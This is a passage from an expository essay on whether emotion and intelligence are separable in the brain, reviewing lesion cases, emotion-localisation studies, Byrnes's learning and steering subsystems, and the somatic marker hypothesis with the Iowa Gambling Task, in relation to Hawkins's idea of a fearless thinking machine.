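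A drug experiment weakened the case for this suggestion. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race and causes breathlessness. The drug acts on the body and probably bypasses the chemical sensors that carbon dioxide stimulates. Both twins became anxious, but only B.G. had a panic attack, compared with four of 15 healthy women. One panic attack in two people is too little evidence that amygdala damage makes panic more likely.

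Both experiments show that people can experience fear without a working amygdala. In interviews after the carbon dioxide test, all three patients said they had been scared of suffocating and dying, as reported in Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"*. S.M. is therefore a poor example of someone with no fear of death. Her injury removed her fear of snakes and knives, but not fear triggered from inside her body.

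Jarrett asks how people who had lived without fear could know they were feeling it. S.M. uses words such as "fear" and "anxiety" correctly in conversation, and the patients tried to pull off the masks, so their descriptions are credible. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks there is plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to people's responses to threats, but very little that it produces the conscious experience of fear. If he is right, the loss of a response and the loss of a feeling need separate explanations. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a June 2026 review, still describes S.M.'s disorder as involving "a profound absence of fear", which is fair only for threats from outside the body.

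### Twins with the same damage

The twins A.M. and B.G. show how much two people with nearly the same injury can differ. Becker, Mihov and colleagues examined them at the age of 36 in *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala*. Scans showed about 1.1 cubic centimetres of damaged tissue in each twin, in almost the same places. The researchers asked the twins and 15 healthy women to name the emotions in photographs of faces. A.M. performed normally, but B.G. misidentified 91.7 per cent of the fearful faces, compared with 16.1 per cent for the healthy women.

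Loud noises normally make people jump more when they are looking at frightening pictures. This was true of A.M. but not of B.G., although B.G.'s result was only 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, and about one healthy person in fifteen would score that low. A.M. had 17 people in her social network and B.G. had nine, both within the healthy women's range of nine to 37.

While A.M. looked at fearful faces in a scanner, parts of her cortex were more active than in the healthy women, including an area involved in moving the face. B.G.'s scans showed no such difference. Becker and colleagues think A.M. had learned to read fear in other people by using brain areas that help with imitation and empathy. They acknowledge that the disease may instead have begun at different ages in the two sisters, or that some surviving amygdala tissue may work better in A.M. Her wider social life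 could be a result of her ability to read faces, or it could have given her the practice to develop it.

A.M.'s compensation also has limits. Healthy people find an angry face in a crowd faster than a happy one. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, report that the twins showed the opposite pattern. In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, the twins also showed less anxiety-like behaviour than 17 healthy women when choosing whether to approach or avoid something. A.M. can recognise fear in a face, but this does not mean that danger affects her behaviour normally.

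B.G., who reads fearful faces badly, was the twin who panicked after the isoproterenol injection. She rated her breathlessness at 10 out of 10, while A.M. reported none. Khalsa and colleagues suggest that A.M. did not panic because she has trouble sensing her own breathing. If so, reading fear in others and feeling it depend on partly different abilities.

Both twins have average intelligence. *Automatic relevance detection in the absence of a functional amygdala* reports that they performed normally on tests of verbal learning, planning and flexible thinking. Both did less well on a test of short-term concentration and on naming words by their sound, and A.M. had trouble remembering shapes. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets* reports that B.G. still had average intelligence and normal memory at 43.

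The twins' case partly answers the objection that people injured as adults had already learned with their emotions intact. In Urbach-Wiethe disease, damage probably spreads through the amygdala over childhood and adolescence, so the twins did much of their learning while the damage was spreading. But nobody knows how much fear they felt as small children, and they still have other emotions.

Early damage to the amygdala can even increase fear. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites a study in which monkeys that had lost their amygdalae at two weeks old grimaced and screamed more than other monkeys during social encounters. The same review notes that about half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in faces normally. Some researchers have used such findings to argue that emotions depend on networks spread across the brain rather than on separate centres.

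### Drowning without swimming

A person who loses fear still has many other reasons to act. S.M. was curious about snakes, excited by monsters and angry at the people who attacked her. Other injuries remove much of the motivation to do anything.

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, by Verstichel and Larrouy, describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strong strokes and stopped. He breathed out and sank to the bottom. He knew he was drowning and that a few kicks would take him back to the surface, but he could not quite bring himself to make them. His daughter dived in to rescue him, and the sight of her shook him out of his apathy.

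Mr. M. knew the danger and how to escape it, but he lacked something to turn this knowledge into action. His case is the most direct example here of someone who can reason about survival but does nothing to survive. However, it is weaker evidence than a series of tests because it is an anecdote about one afternoon, told partly from his point of view.

His behaviour fits a condition that the neurologist Dominique Laplane called loss of psychic self-activation. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, people with this condition hardly move or speak unless prompted. They lose interest in things they used to enjoy and describe their minds as empty. Damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain is a common cause. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* notes that they may sit or lie in the same place all day without speaking,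 although prompting from others can partly and temporarily reverse this.

*Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia* (Laplane and colleagues, 1984) describes three people with brain damage from poisoning. They had little or no difficulty moving, and their intellectual abilities were normal. They rarely began anything on their own but could act when prompted. Some repeated pointless mental or physical activities that looked like compulsions.

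These cases support the claim that someone can keep the ability to reason and lose most of the drive to use it. However, an intelligence test is close to ideal for such a person, because the examiner's questions supply the prompting that the patient's own brain no longer does. A normal score shows what these people can do when asked, but it is little evidence of how well they would manage if left alone. They would presumably do badly, since an intelligent person who never starts anything reaches few goals.

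Lacking drive is also different from lacking a goal. Some people with brain injuries have a related problem called adynamia, which makes it hard to start or finish a task. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* explains that they often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. A person may care about her sister and intend to phone her every morning, but never do it, and her family might mistake this for indifference.

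Brain damage does not always leave thinking as intact as it was in Laplane's patients. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes someone who had strokes in part of the basal ganglia and in both thalami, structures deep in the brain that pass signals to and from the cortex. The patient lost initiative but also had trouble with planning and control, and made up false memories without meaning to deceive anyone. A single stroke can damage several circuits, so a case like this can't show whether thinking needs motivation. Only patients like Laplane's, who lost motivation but could still think, can show that.

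Patients who lose initiative usually lose some emotion too. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes their emotions as flattened and their reactions as weak and short-lived. This makes it hard to tell whether Mr. M. failed to swim because he did not care about drowning or because he could not get started. The difference matters because a person who cannot get started may still have a reason to live, which a person who does not care has lost. His reaction to his daughter makes it unlikely that he simply could not move, but it fits either explanation.

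### Pain that does not matter

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which a person notices pain but is not bothered by it. In *Asymbolia for Pain* (1988), Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all of whom had damage to the insula. They could feel a pinprick and tell sharp from dull, but they did not pull away or become upset in the usual way, and they did not learn to protect themselves.

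These cases suggest that sensing an injury is separate from minding it, although most people assume that pain is unpleasant by its nature. McCarthy's machine could similarly know that its battery was low without fearing it. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015) that no pain matters to these patients because they have lost a general concern for their own bodies. If he is right, the insula helps make people protect themselves. But the condition is poor evidence about intelligence, because a stroke that damages the insula often damages nearby areas too, including areas needed for language.

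### Rage without a cortex

If emotion and intelligence are separate, it should also be possible to lose most of the ability to reason and keep some emotions. In 1928, the physiologist Philip Bard removed the cortex and other front parts of the brain from cats. The slightest touch could then make them arch their backs, growl, lash their tails and bare their claws, as if enraged. This behaviour survived as long as the rear part of the hypothalamus remained connected to the brainstem, and disappeared when he cut further back.

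Physiologists called this "sham rage" because they doubted that the cats felt angry. An ordinary cat that is angry with a dog attacks the dog, but these cats clawed and bit at nothing in particular. The deeper parts of the brain can evidently organise the outward signs of rage without the cortex, but they do not direct the attacks well. The cortex may also normally restrain rage, since the operation made the cats much easier to provoke.

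Children with hydranencephaly are born with most of the cortex missing, usually because something cut off its blood supply before birth, and fluid fills the space. The neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with several of these children and their families, and described them in *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007). None of the children could speak, but he reported that they smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried, fussed and arched their backs when not. They also preferred some people, toys and music to others.

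Merker took this as evidence that the brainstem can support a simple form of consciousness. A more cautious reader can accept that the children express emotions and leave open what they feel. Their parents may notice signs that a stranger would miss, but they may also read too much into a smile. Many of these children also have some fragments of cortex, which Merker argued were unlikely to work, but this is hard to establish for every child.

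### How much a handful of patients can prove

S.M. has a normal IQ and no fear of snakes, while a child with almost no cortex smiles and cries but cannot solve problems. Together these cases resemble a double dissociation between emotion and intelligence, although the emotions differ. S.M. lost one kind of fear, while Bard's cats showed rage and Merker's children showed pleasure and distress. A better match for S.M. would be someone who had lost the ability to reason but still feared snakes.

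There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests. Studies of amygdala damage repeatedly involve the same patients, S.M., A.M. and B.G., because so few people have damage limited to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. If one of them is unusual for some other reason, that could distort every study of her. Researchers are also more likely to write about a woman who strokes snakes than about a patient with similar damage who is only slightly calmer than average.

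Even so, some conclusions need only one patient. If the scans and reports are accurate, a single person who feels fear without a working amygdala shows that not all fear requires the amygdala. Three such people panicked twice. Likewise, one person with a normal IQ and no fear of outside threats shows that a normal IQ doesn't require such fear. But as the twins illustrate, a few patients cannot show how common these patterns are or what would happen to other people with the same injury.

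Normal test scores may also hide serious problems. A patient called Elliot scored high on tests after damage to his frontal lobes, but made disastrous decisions about his life. S.M. is not known for such bad decisions, but she also gets into trouble that no one would predict from her IQ.

None of these people comes close to the emotionless machine that Hawkins describes. S.M. still feels curiosity and anger, and she feels terror when she cannot breathe. Laplane's patients lost most of their initiative and depended on other people to prompt them to act. The injuries show that a person can lose a particular fear, or much of their drive, and still reason well when asked, but not that a person could lose every emotion and drive and still pursue goals without help.

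## Does the brain have separate centres for emotion?

When Hawkins says that a machine could copy the neocortex and leave out fear, he assumes that thinking and wanting happen in different parts of the brain. Most people know this idea from the "triune brain", a theory the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s. If emotion has its own centres, an engineer can leave them out, but it is harder to say what to leave out if the same tissue handles both emotion and thought.

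### Why neuroscientists reject the layered brain

MacLean thought that evolution had built the human brain in three layers. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) describes the first as a reptilian layer that included parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia and handled instinct and routine. In MacLean's account, early mammals added the limbic system, a ring of structures around the top of the brainstem, for maternal care, calls and play. Later mammals added the neocortex and thalamus for perception, thought and language. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) quotes MacLean comparing the layers to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

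Reptiles have structures related to both the limbic system and the neocortex, although this theory predicts that they should have neither. These structures are part of the pallium, the roof of the front part of the brain. The pallium is layered in mammals and reptiles, and made up of clumps of cells in birds. In all three groups, it supports learning and problem-solving as well as emotional and social responses, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*. Biologists used to think the neocortex originated with reptilian ancestors over 300 million years ago. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (2022) reports that recent studies trace its basic connections and functions back to the first vertebrates. Evolution seems to have enlarged and rearranged existing parts.

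Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen made this case to psychologists in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). According to their abstract, which appears in New Savanna's *Stop calling it the lizard brain* (2022), neurobiologists discredited the layered view long ago, but it is still common in introductory psychology textbooks.

The layers also put the boundary between emotion and thought in an odd place. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* (2013) explains that in mammals the pallium develops into the neocortex, the hippocampus (which people need for forming memories) and part of the amygdala. Part of the amygdala, the supposed fear centre, therefore comes from the same tissue as the neocortex, the supposed organ of intelligence. The patient whose strokes damaged both the thalamus and basal ganglia, which Hawkins counts as old, had trouble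 planning as well as getting started.

Fear and reasoning could still use separate brain systems, even if those systems evolved at the same time. Hawkins could drop the words "old" and "new" and still be right that fear arises outside the neocortex. Whether he is right depends on whether emotions have their own locations in the brain.

### Looking for fear in brain scans

Lindquist, Wager and colleagues tested this in *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), a meta-analysis that pooled results from brain-scanning studies published from 1990 to 2007. In these studies, people either experienced anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, or perceived one of these emotions in somebody else. Each result compared the emotion with a neutral state.

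Lindquist and colleagues tested four popular claims from earlier research, which had linked fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, anger to the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes, and sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere. They looked for regions that were both consistent, meaning active whenever a person felt the emotion, and specific, meaning active only for that emotion.

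Every region that became active for one emotion also became active for at least one other. Compared with the rest of the brain, the amygdala was more consistently active when people perceived fear in others than when they perceived other emotions, but the proportion of studies that found it active was not significantly higher for fear. When people felt emotions themselves, the amygdala showed a consistent increase in activity for disgust but not for fear.

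The evidence for the other claims was little better. The right insula responded to other people's disgust, but the left insula was more likely to be active when people were angry. The anterior cingulate was no more consistently active for sadness than for other emotions. The claim about anger had partial support, since the left orbitofrontal cortex was more likely to be active in angry people, but so were several other areas on the left side of the brain.

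Lindquist and colleagues suggest that the amygdala responds to anything important that the rest of the brain cannot easily predict. This would explain why new and unusual things activate it even when they are harmless. It would also explain why activity in the amygdala falls when people prepare to give a speech to an audience, since they have nothing unusual in front of them to look at. Many people find giving a speech frightening, so this fall is hard to explain if the amygdala is a fear centre.

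Later work mostly supports this. *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues, 2016) pooled 397 studies with 6,827 participants and found that pleasant and unpleasant feelings largely involve the same brain regions. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (2022) used brain scans of people experiencing emotions such as anger, sadness and happiness to test eight predictions fixed in advance. It also found mechanisms shared by different emotions, and considerable variation between individuals.

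But a brain scanner is a crude tool for finding separate emotion centres, because it measures changes in blood flow across a great many cells at once. It would not distinguish two adjacent groups of neurons, even if one produced only fear and the other only rage. Lindquist and colleagues concede that they could hardly test whether activity in a brainstem region as small as the periaqueductal grey was specific to one emotion. This is a serious gap, because the region is one of the places where believers in separate emotion systems expect to find them.

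An emotion could also have a recognisable pattern of activity across the brain without having a centre. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) pooled 148 studies and used the pattern across the whole brain to identify which of five emotions each study had involved. The method was right about two thirds of the time, compared with about one fifth for guessing. Brain activity therefore does differ between fear and anger, but apparently not because each uses a different part of the brain.

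### Three explanations of one fright

Suppose a man walking in the woods nearly steps on a snake. He jumps back, his heart pounds and he feels afraid. Neuroscientists disagree about how these events are connected.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who worked on both meta-analyses, thinks the man's brain constructs his fear. One ingredient is what she calls core affect, a general sense of how the body is doing, which can be pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated. The brain uses past experience, including concepts such as "fear", to interpret that sense in the current situation. If the man's heart pounded the same way just before a wedding, he might experience it as excitement. The brain also uses these ingredients for memory, perception and language, so Barrett doesn't expect any circuit to be used only for fear.

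The scanning results are good evidence for Barrett's view, and so is the variety of ways frightened animals behave. A rat facing a threat may freeze, run away or kick its bedding towards the danger, and these actions depend on different circuits. Barrett and her colleagues ask which of these circuits is supposed to be the fear circuit. The hardest cases for her view are the children born with almost no cortex, who cry and fuss although they presumably have no concept of distress. She could answer that these children have core affect but not emotions, though the disagreement would then be partly about what to call an emotion.

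In 2016, Joseph LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine proposed that different brain circuits produce the bodily reaction to a threat and the feeling of fear. On their account, a defensive circuit that includes the amygdala makes a person jump and their heart race, and it can do this without the person being aware of anything. Conscious fear comes from other circuits, mainly in the cortex, through which the person recognises that they are in danger. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers show people a threatening picture too briefly for them to notice it. The amygdala can respond, and the people may even sweat, but they report no fear. LeDoux and Pine think this also helps to explain why drugs that make rats less timid often disappoint anxious patients. The drugs may change the behaviour without changing the feeling much.

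Jaak Panksepp, who founded affective neuroscience, thought that emotional feelings begin beneath the cortex, in systems that all mammals share. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, lists them as seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic, grief and play. On this view, when a man jumps away from a snake, the circuits that make him jump also make him feel afraid, and his cortex adds the thought that it was a snake.

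Panksepp's best evidence comes from stimulating these circuits. A weak electric current at particular points deep in the brain can make an animal attack or flee, and animals learn to avoid places where they have received the current, as if the current felt bad. People have reported sudden fear when surgeons stimulated the periaqueductal grey. Young rats that lost their cortex soon after birth still play. Barrett and her colleagues accept that mammals have inherited circuits for freezing, attacking and nursing their young. They deny that such a circuit amounts to an emotion, because people can act in many different ways when frightened, and in some of the same ways when angry.

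All three accounts therefore include inherited machinery for defence, but they differ in what they imply about Hawkins's machine. If Panksepp is right, a copy of the neocortex would lack the source of fear, much as Hawkins says. LeDoux and Pine's account makes this conclusion less certain, because the neocortex contributes heavily to felt fear. A copy would have no racing heart, but it might still be able to represent itself as being in danger. On Barrett's account, the machine would have no body to regulate and so would lack one of the main ingredients of fear, although it could learn the concept.

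### A man who lost both insulae

Scans show that the front part of the insula becomes active when people notice a wide range of bodily states, and Craig argued in *How do you feel — now?* that it has a central role in human awareness. Others went further and treated the insula as the brain's only source of feeling, which makes it a useful test of whether emotion has a separate centre.

Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested whether human feeling requires the insula by studying a man they call Patient B. In 1975, when he was 48, herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, destroyed his insula on both sides. He kept every aspect of feeling that they examined, so human feeling does not always require the insula. Damasio and colleagues propose that the brainstem, which receives signals from the body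 first, produces basic feelings, which the cortex then repeats and connects with decisions and imagination.

Patient B.'s case supports the first half of that proposal only indirectly. His other damage was extensive and included most of the limbic system, but he still had a good deal of cortex, which could have taken over. The brainstem idea is also very hard to test by studying injuries. In *Herpes Simplex Encephalitis*, Barrett discusses a patient called Roger, who lost his amygdala and all the limbic parts of his cortex but kept his hypothalamus and brainstem. She notes that he could not have stayed alive and conscious without those. No patient will therefore be able to describe having a cortex but no brainstem.

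The insula still matters for emotion. *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion* (Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues, 2015) found that damage to the insula made people less sensitive to other people's emotions. The six patients with pain asymbolia also had insula damage, and pain did not bother them. They may have differed from Patient B. partly because their doctors examined them soon after their strokes, while Patient B.'s brain had years to reorganise. A part of the brain can contribute to an ability in one person without being necessary for it in everyone.

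### Emotion and thought in the same networks

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa doubts that the brain divides into emotional and cognitive parts. The amygdala connects with most of the cortex and helps to direct attention and learning, which psychologists usually count as cognition. S.M., for example, has trouble recognising fear in faces partly because her attention does not go to people's eyes. When researchers told her to look there, she could recognise the fear.

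Pessoa also points to parts of the cortex that combine emotion and cognition. In one experiment, people watched short films that put them in a pleasant, neutral or anxious mood, then did a memory task with either words or faces. Activity in the sides of the prefrontal cortex depended on the combination of mood and task, which would not happen in a region that responded only to one or the other.

*The embodied brain* (2015) concludes more generally from such results that what a region does at any moment depends on the network it is working with, so nobody could tell what it is doing by looking at that region alone. If Pessoa is right, an engineer cannot cross out the emotional parts on a diagram of the human brain, because many of them also help people to think.

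But even when two abilities share many parts of the brain, damage to one part can impair one ability and spare the other. S.M., for example, lost fear but had a normal IQ. Pessoa's evidence counts against a clean division of emotion and reasoning by brain region, but it does not show that losing a particular emotion must stop reasoning from working.

### Dividing the brain by what it learns

Steve Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* introduces as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks Hawkins was right to divide the brain but put the boundary in the wrong place. Byrnes divides it by whether each part has to learn its job, rather than by how old the part is. The "learning subsystem" starts out producing useless outputs and improves through experience. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, and makes up over 90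 per cent of the brain's volume. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows instructions that the genes specify. It can act on its own and also trains the learning subsystem with rewards and other signals. A squirrel's steering subsystem might reward burying nuts, for example, and a person's might reward gaining status.

Mice show why an animal needs both. A dark shape growing larger overhead often means that a bird is about to strike, and a mouse that has to learn this from experience may be killed before it does. A circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects such shapes and connects directly to the circuits that make it run away. According to Byrnes, the visual cortex could not do this because it learns from scratch, so the genes cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent a bird, or connect those neurons to the escape circuits. The steering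 subsystem therefore needs simple senses of its own. Fruit flies process smell in a similar way, with signals going both to a region that learns and to one with built-in responses.

This division answers the evolutionary objection. Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and that human intelligence comes largely from enlarging the learning subsystem. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain that contains most of the learning machinery, makes up 87 per cent of the human brain, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's, 77 per cent of certain parrots', 45 per cent of a crocodile's and 22 per cent of a frog's. Parrots fit this pattern well, though they lack a mammalian-style neocortex.

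Byrnes's theory is also consistent with the fact that "old" parts of the brain such as the basal ganglia help people think, because he counts most of the basal ganglia among the parts that learn. It is compatible with Pessoa's shared networks too, since Byrnes does not assign emotion to one subsystem and reasoning to the other. A person who worries about debt, for example, needs a learned concept of debt and an innate reason to mind having it, so the worry involves both subsystems. The theory also does not require a separate inherited circuit for every emotion named in English, which removes much of Byrnes's disagreement with Barrett.

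Byrnes's scheme does not settle where feelings occur, the question on which LeDoux and Pine disagree with Panksepp. It also depends on the cortex learning nearly everything from experience. Byrnes allows that genes set up the cortex's overall wiring and learning rules, but a critic who thinks they also supply some of its knowledge would divide the brain differently.

The repair also weakens the reassurance Hawkins wanted. Hawkins tends to attribute people's higher aims, such as understanding the universe, to the neocortex, and hunger and lust to the older brain. Byrnes thinks every motive, including curiosity, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, so a machine's replacement for the older brain would have to supply more than Hawkins suggests. The replacement could omit fear of spiders, but Byrnes suspects it would need to include curiosity, at least early in training.

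### From a brain to a machine

Even a perfect map of the human brain would not show what a machine must have. Brain injuries show only which parts people need, just as removing a petrol car's fuel pump shows only that this kind of car needs one. An electric car runs without a fuel pump. Brains also differ in this way. Birds solve problems using clumps of cells where mammals have the layered sheet of the neocortex, so a crow can manage without a layer that might be indispensable to a person.

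Inferring what a machine will lack is just as risky. Even if all human fear started in the brainstem, a machine without a brainstem might still acquire something like fear from its training. Hawkins assumes this will not happen by accident.

Olkowski makes a similar leap in the other direction. She argues from Panksepp's work that thought depends on ancient, chemical and emotional processes in the brainstem, and concludes that engineers cannot reproduce a mind in silicon. But Panksepp's experiments show where in an animal's brain certain processes take place, not whether a computer could carry out the same processes or think without them. Inferring from computers to brains fails too. In Brain Inspired's *BI 152 Michael L. Anderson*, a discussion of how the brain reuses its parts, one speaker warns that getting a neural network to do something does not show that the brain does it the same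 way.

Byrnes's account of curiosity shows how the same behaviour can have different sources. He thinks an AI would probably need a built-in curiosity drive at first, because a system that knows nothing has no reason to explore. If its designers later turned that drive off and asked it to invent a better solar cell, it might still look for surprising results, because it had learned that they help with inventing things. Someone who found no active curiosity centre in the machine could therefore wrongly conclude that it had stopped exploring.

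## Can people decide well when brain injury has blunted their emotions?

Some people with damage low in the frontal lobes still do well on intelligence tests but can no longer run their own lives. Many of them also seem emotionally flat. An essay published by Edge draws on one of these patients to argue that deciding requires wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is fundamentally emotional. It concludes that people have nothing to fear from a machine that thinks without feeling, because it would never decide to do anything. The same reasoning would apply to Hawkins's fearless machine.

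### Elliot's tests and Elliot's life

The essay's example is Elliot, whom researchers also call EVR. Before his illness he was a successful accountant. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as happily married, a father of two and a leader in his community. At 35, he had surgery to remove a large brain tumour and was left with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

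Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio published his case in 1985. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, recount that he lost work because he had become unreliable and disorganised, then went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture. His marriage ended, a new relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. He had trouble with small choices too, and according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

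None of this showed up in his test results. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he got a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires people to work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. His memory was intact. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, he solved them about as well as healthy people did, so he could presumably have given a friend sound advice about the venture that ruined him.

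Like S.M., Elliot scored well on tests but pursued his own goals badly, so researchers devised looser tests that were more like everyday life. In one, people with damage like Elliot's had to search for an apartment. They took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable options.

Damasio suspected that the cause was emotional. People with this damage sweat less than others when they look at disturbing pictures, and Elliot had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings. But one injury can cause two separate problems, so the flat emotions may not have caused the bad decisions. Patients like Elliot also still have emotions, though altered ones, and the changes vary. Schneider and Koenigs cite one study in which patients reported sharp drops in negative emotion, and another in which they responded normally to attempts to change their mood and were gloomier than average. Many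 patients are also irritable.

### From a bad experience to a shorter list

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, review it in detail. Suppose a woman once lent money to a charming colleague who never paid it back, and he now suggests that they open a café together. On Damasio's account, her brain handles the suggestion like this:

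1. When she lost the money, she was upset, and her body changed. Her stomach tightened and her heart sped up.
2. Her brain connected that bodily state with the situation that led to it. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is crucial for making this connection.
3. When she imagines running the café, her brain brings part of the state back. Her body may actually react, or her brain may only simulate the reaction, which is quicker. Damasio calls these the "body loop" and the "as-if loop".
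4. The returning state marks the café as a bad option. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing. A happy experience would have marked the option as good.
5. She drops the café and saves her careful reasoning for the options that remain.

Someone who lacks these markers has to rely on careful reasoning alone for every decision. In a complicated situation, that person may deliberate endlessly or choose something that other people would dismiss at once. Elliot did the first when choosing restaurants and the second with his business.

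The hypothesis gives emotion a limited job. Emotion shortens the list, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis still does much of the work.

### Four decks of cards

To measure Elliot's problem in a laboratory, Bechara and colleagues invented a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player borrows $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much profit as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays out, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know that the game ends after 100 cards or that the experimenters have fixed the order of the penalties.

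| Deck | Payment per card | Payments over ten cards | Penalties over ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | one of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players began by favouring decks A and B, which pay more, but gradually moved to C and D. Elliot and six similar patients also tried every deck, but kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, although several of them had poor memories. Elliot did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months after that, whereas healthy players improved with repetition.

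To check whether the patients were just greedy or did not mind losing, the researchers made a version with large penalties up front and even larger rewards later. Greedy players should have done well, but the immediate penalties put the patients off. Bechara and colleagues concluded that these patients respond to immediate outcomes, good or bad, and called this "myopia" for the future.

The researchers then measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Healthy players and patients both sweated after a win or a loss. After a while, healthy players also began to sweat before they took a card, and sweated more before choosing from A or B. The patients never began to sweat before taking a card.

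*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) reports the best-known version of the experiment, in which the researchers also asked ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. Before the healthy players could say which decks were good, they had started to prefer those decks and to sweat before risky choices. About three of them played well without ever working the game out, while three of the patients still played badly after they had worked it out.

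The result from those three patients is the most important one for the argument about intelligence and emotion, because they had the knowledge but it did not help them. However, there were only three of them, and other researchers soon offered different explanations.

### What the players knew

"Tell me all you know" is a vague question, and a player who has only a tentative idea may keep quiet about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with 20 students who answered the original questions and 20 who answered much more detailed ones. The second group rated every deck, named the one they would choose if they had to stick with it, and estimated its wins and losses. The researchers could then calculate what each player ought to expect from a deck:

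expected result per card = payment − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

If a player said that deck B paid $100 a card and charged $1,250 about once in ten cards, those figures would give an expected result of $100 − (1 ÷ 10) × $1,250, or a loss of $25 a card.

From the first round of questions, after only 20 cards, most players could identify one of the decks that had served them best so far. Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did. Apart from a few choices that looked like chance, only one player chose well without figures to justify it, and she could explain her choice in words. The detailed questions did not seem to teach the players the game, since the two groups played about equally well.

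This removes most of the reason to think that players' bodies react to the bad decks before the players consciously know which decks are bad. It does not show that conscious knowledge guided the choices, as Maia and McClelland acknowledge, because people can give a good explanation when asked without having used it to choose. Maia and McClelland also did not measure sweating, so they could not compare when it began with when the players knew which decks were bad.

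Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that it does not matter whether the signals are conscious. Their hypothesis is that emotional signals help people act on what they know, and they took healthy students who knew more than their choices showed as further evidence that knowledge is not enough. This is a fair defence of Damasio's original idea, which always allowed for conscious gut feelings. But they gave up the most striking claim of the 1997 paper, and Dunn and colleagues call this a retreat. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, still presents the hypothesis as the claim that emotion comes before explicit knowledge, the version that Maia and McClelland's results weaken most.

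### What the sweating means

The bad decks also have the biggest wins and losses, so players might sweat because the stakes are high. Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by giving the good decks the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio and his colleagues replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. That is consistent with the hypothesis, but it means that players would need some signal besides sweating to know whether to take a card, and nobody had measured one.

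People can also learn the game without the sweat response. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which 96 students played a modified version. Only the best-performing third sweated more before risky choices, but the middle third also learned to prefer the good decks.

Other laboratories have reproduced the basic card-playing result more often than not, and most of those that measured sweating also found that players sweated more before choosing from a bad deck. Healthy players vary a good deal, however. About one in five chooses more often from the bad decks, presumably without making ruinous decisions in daily life.

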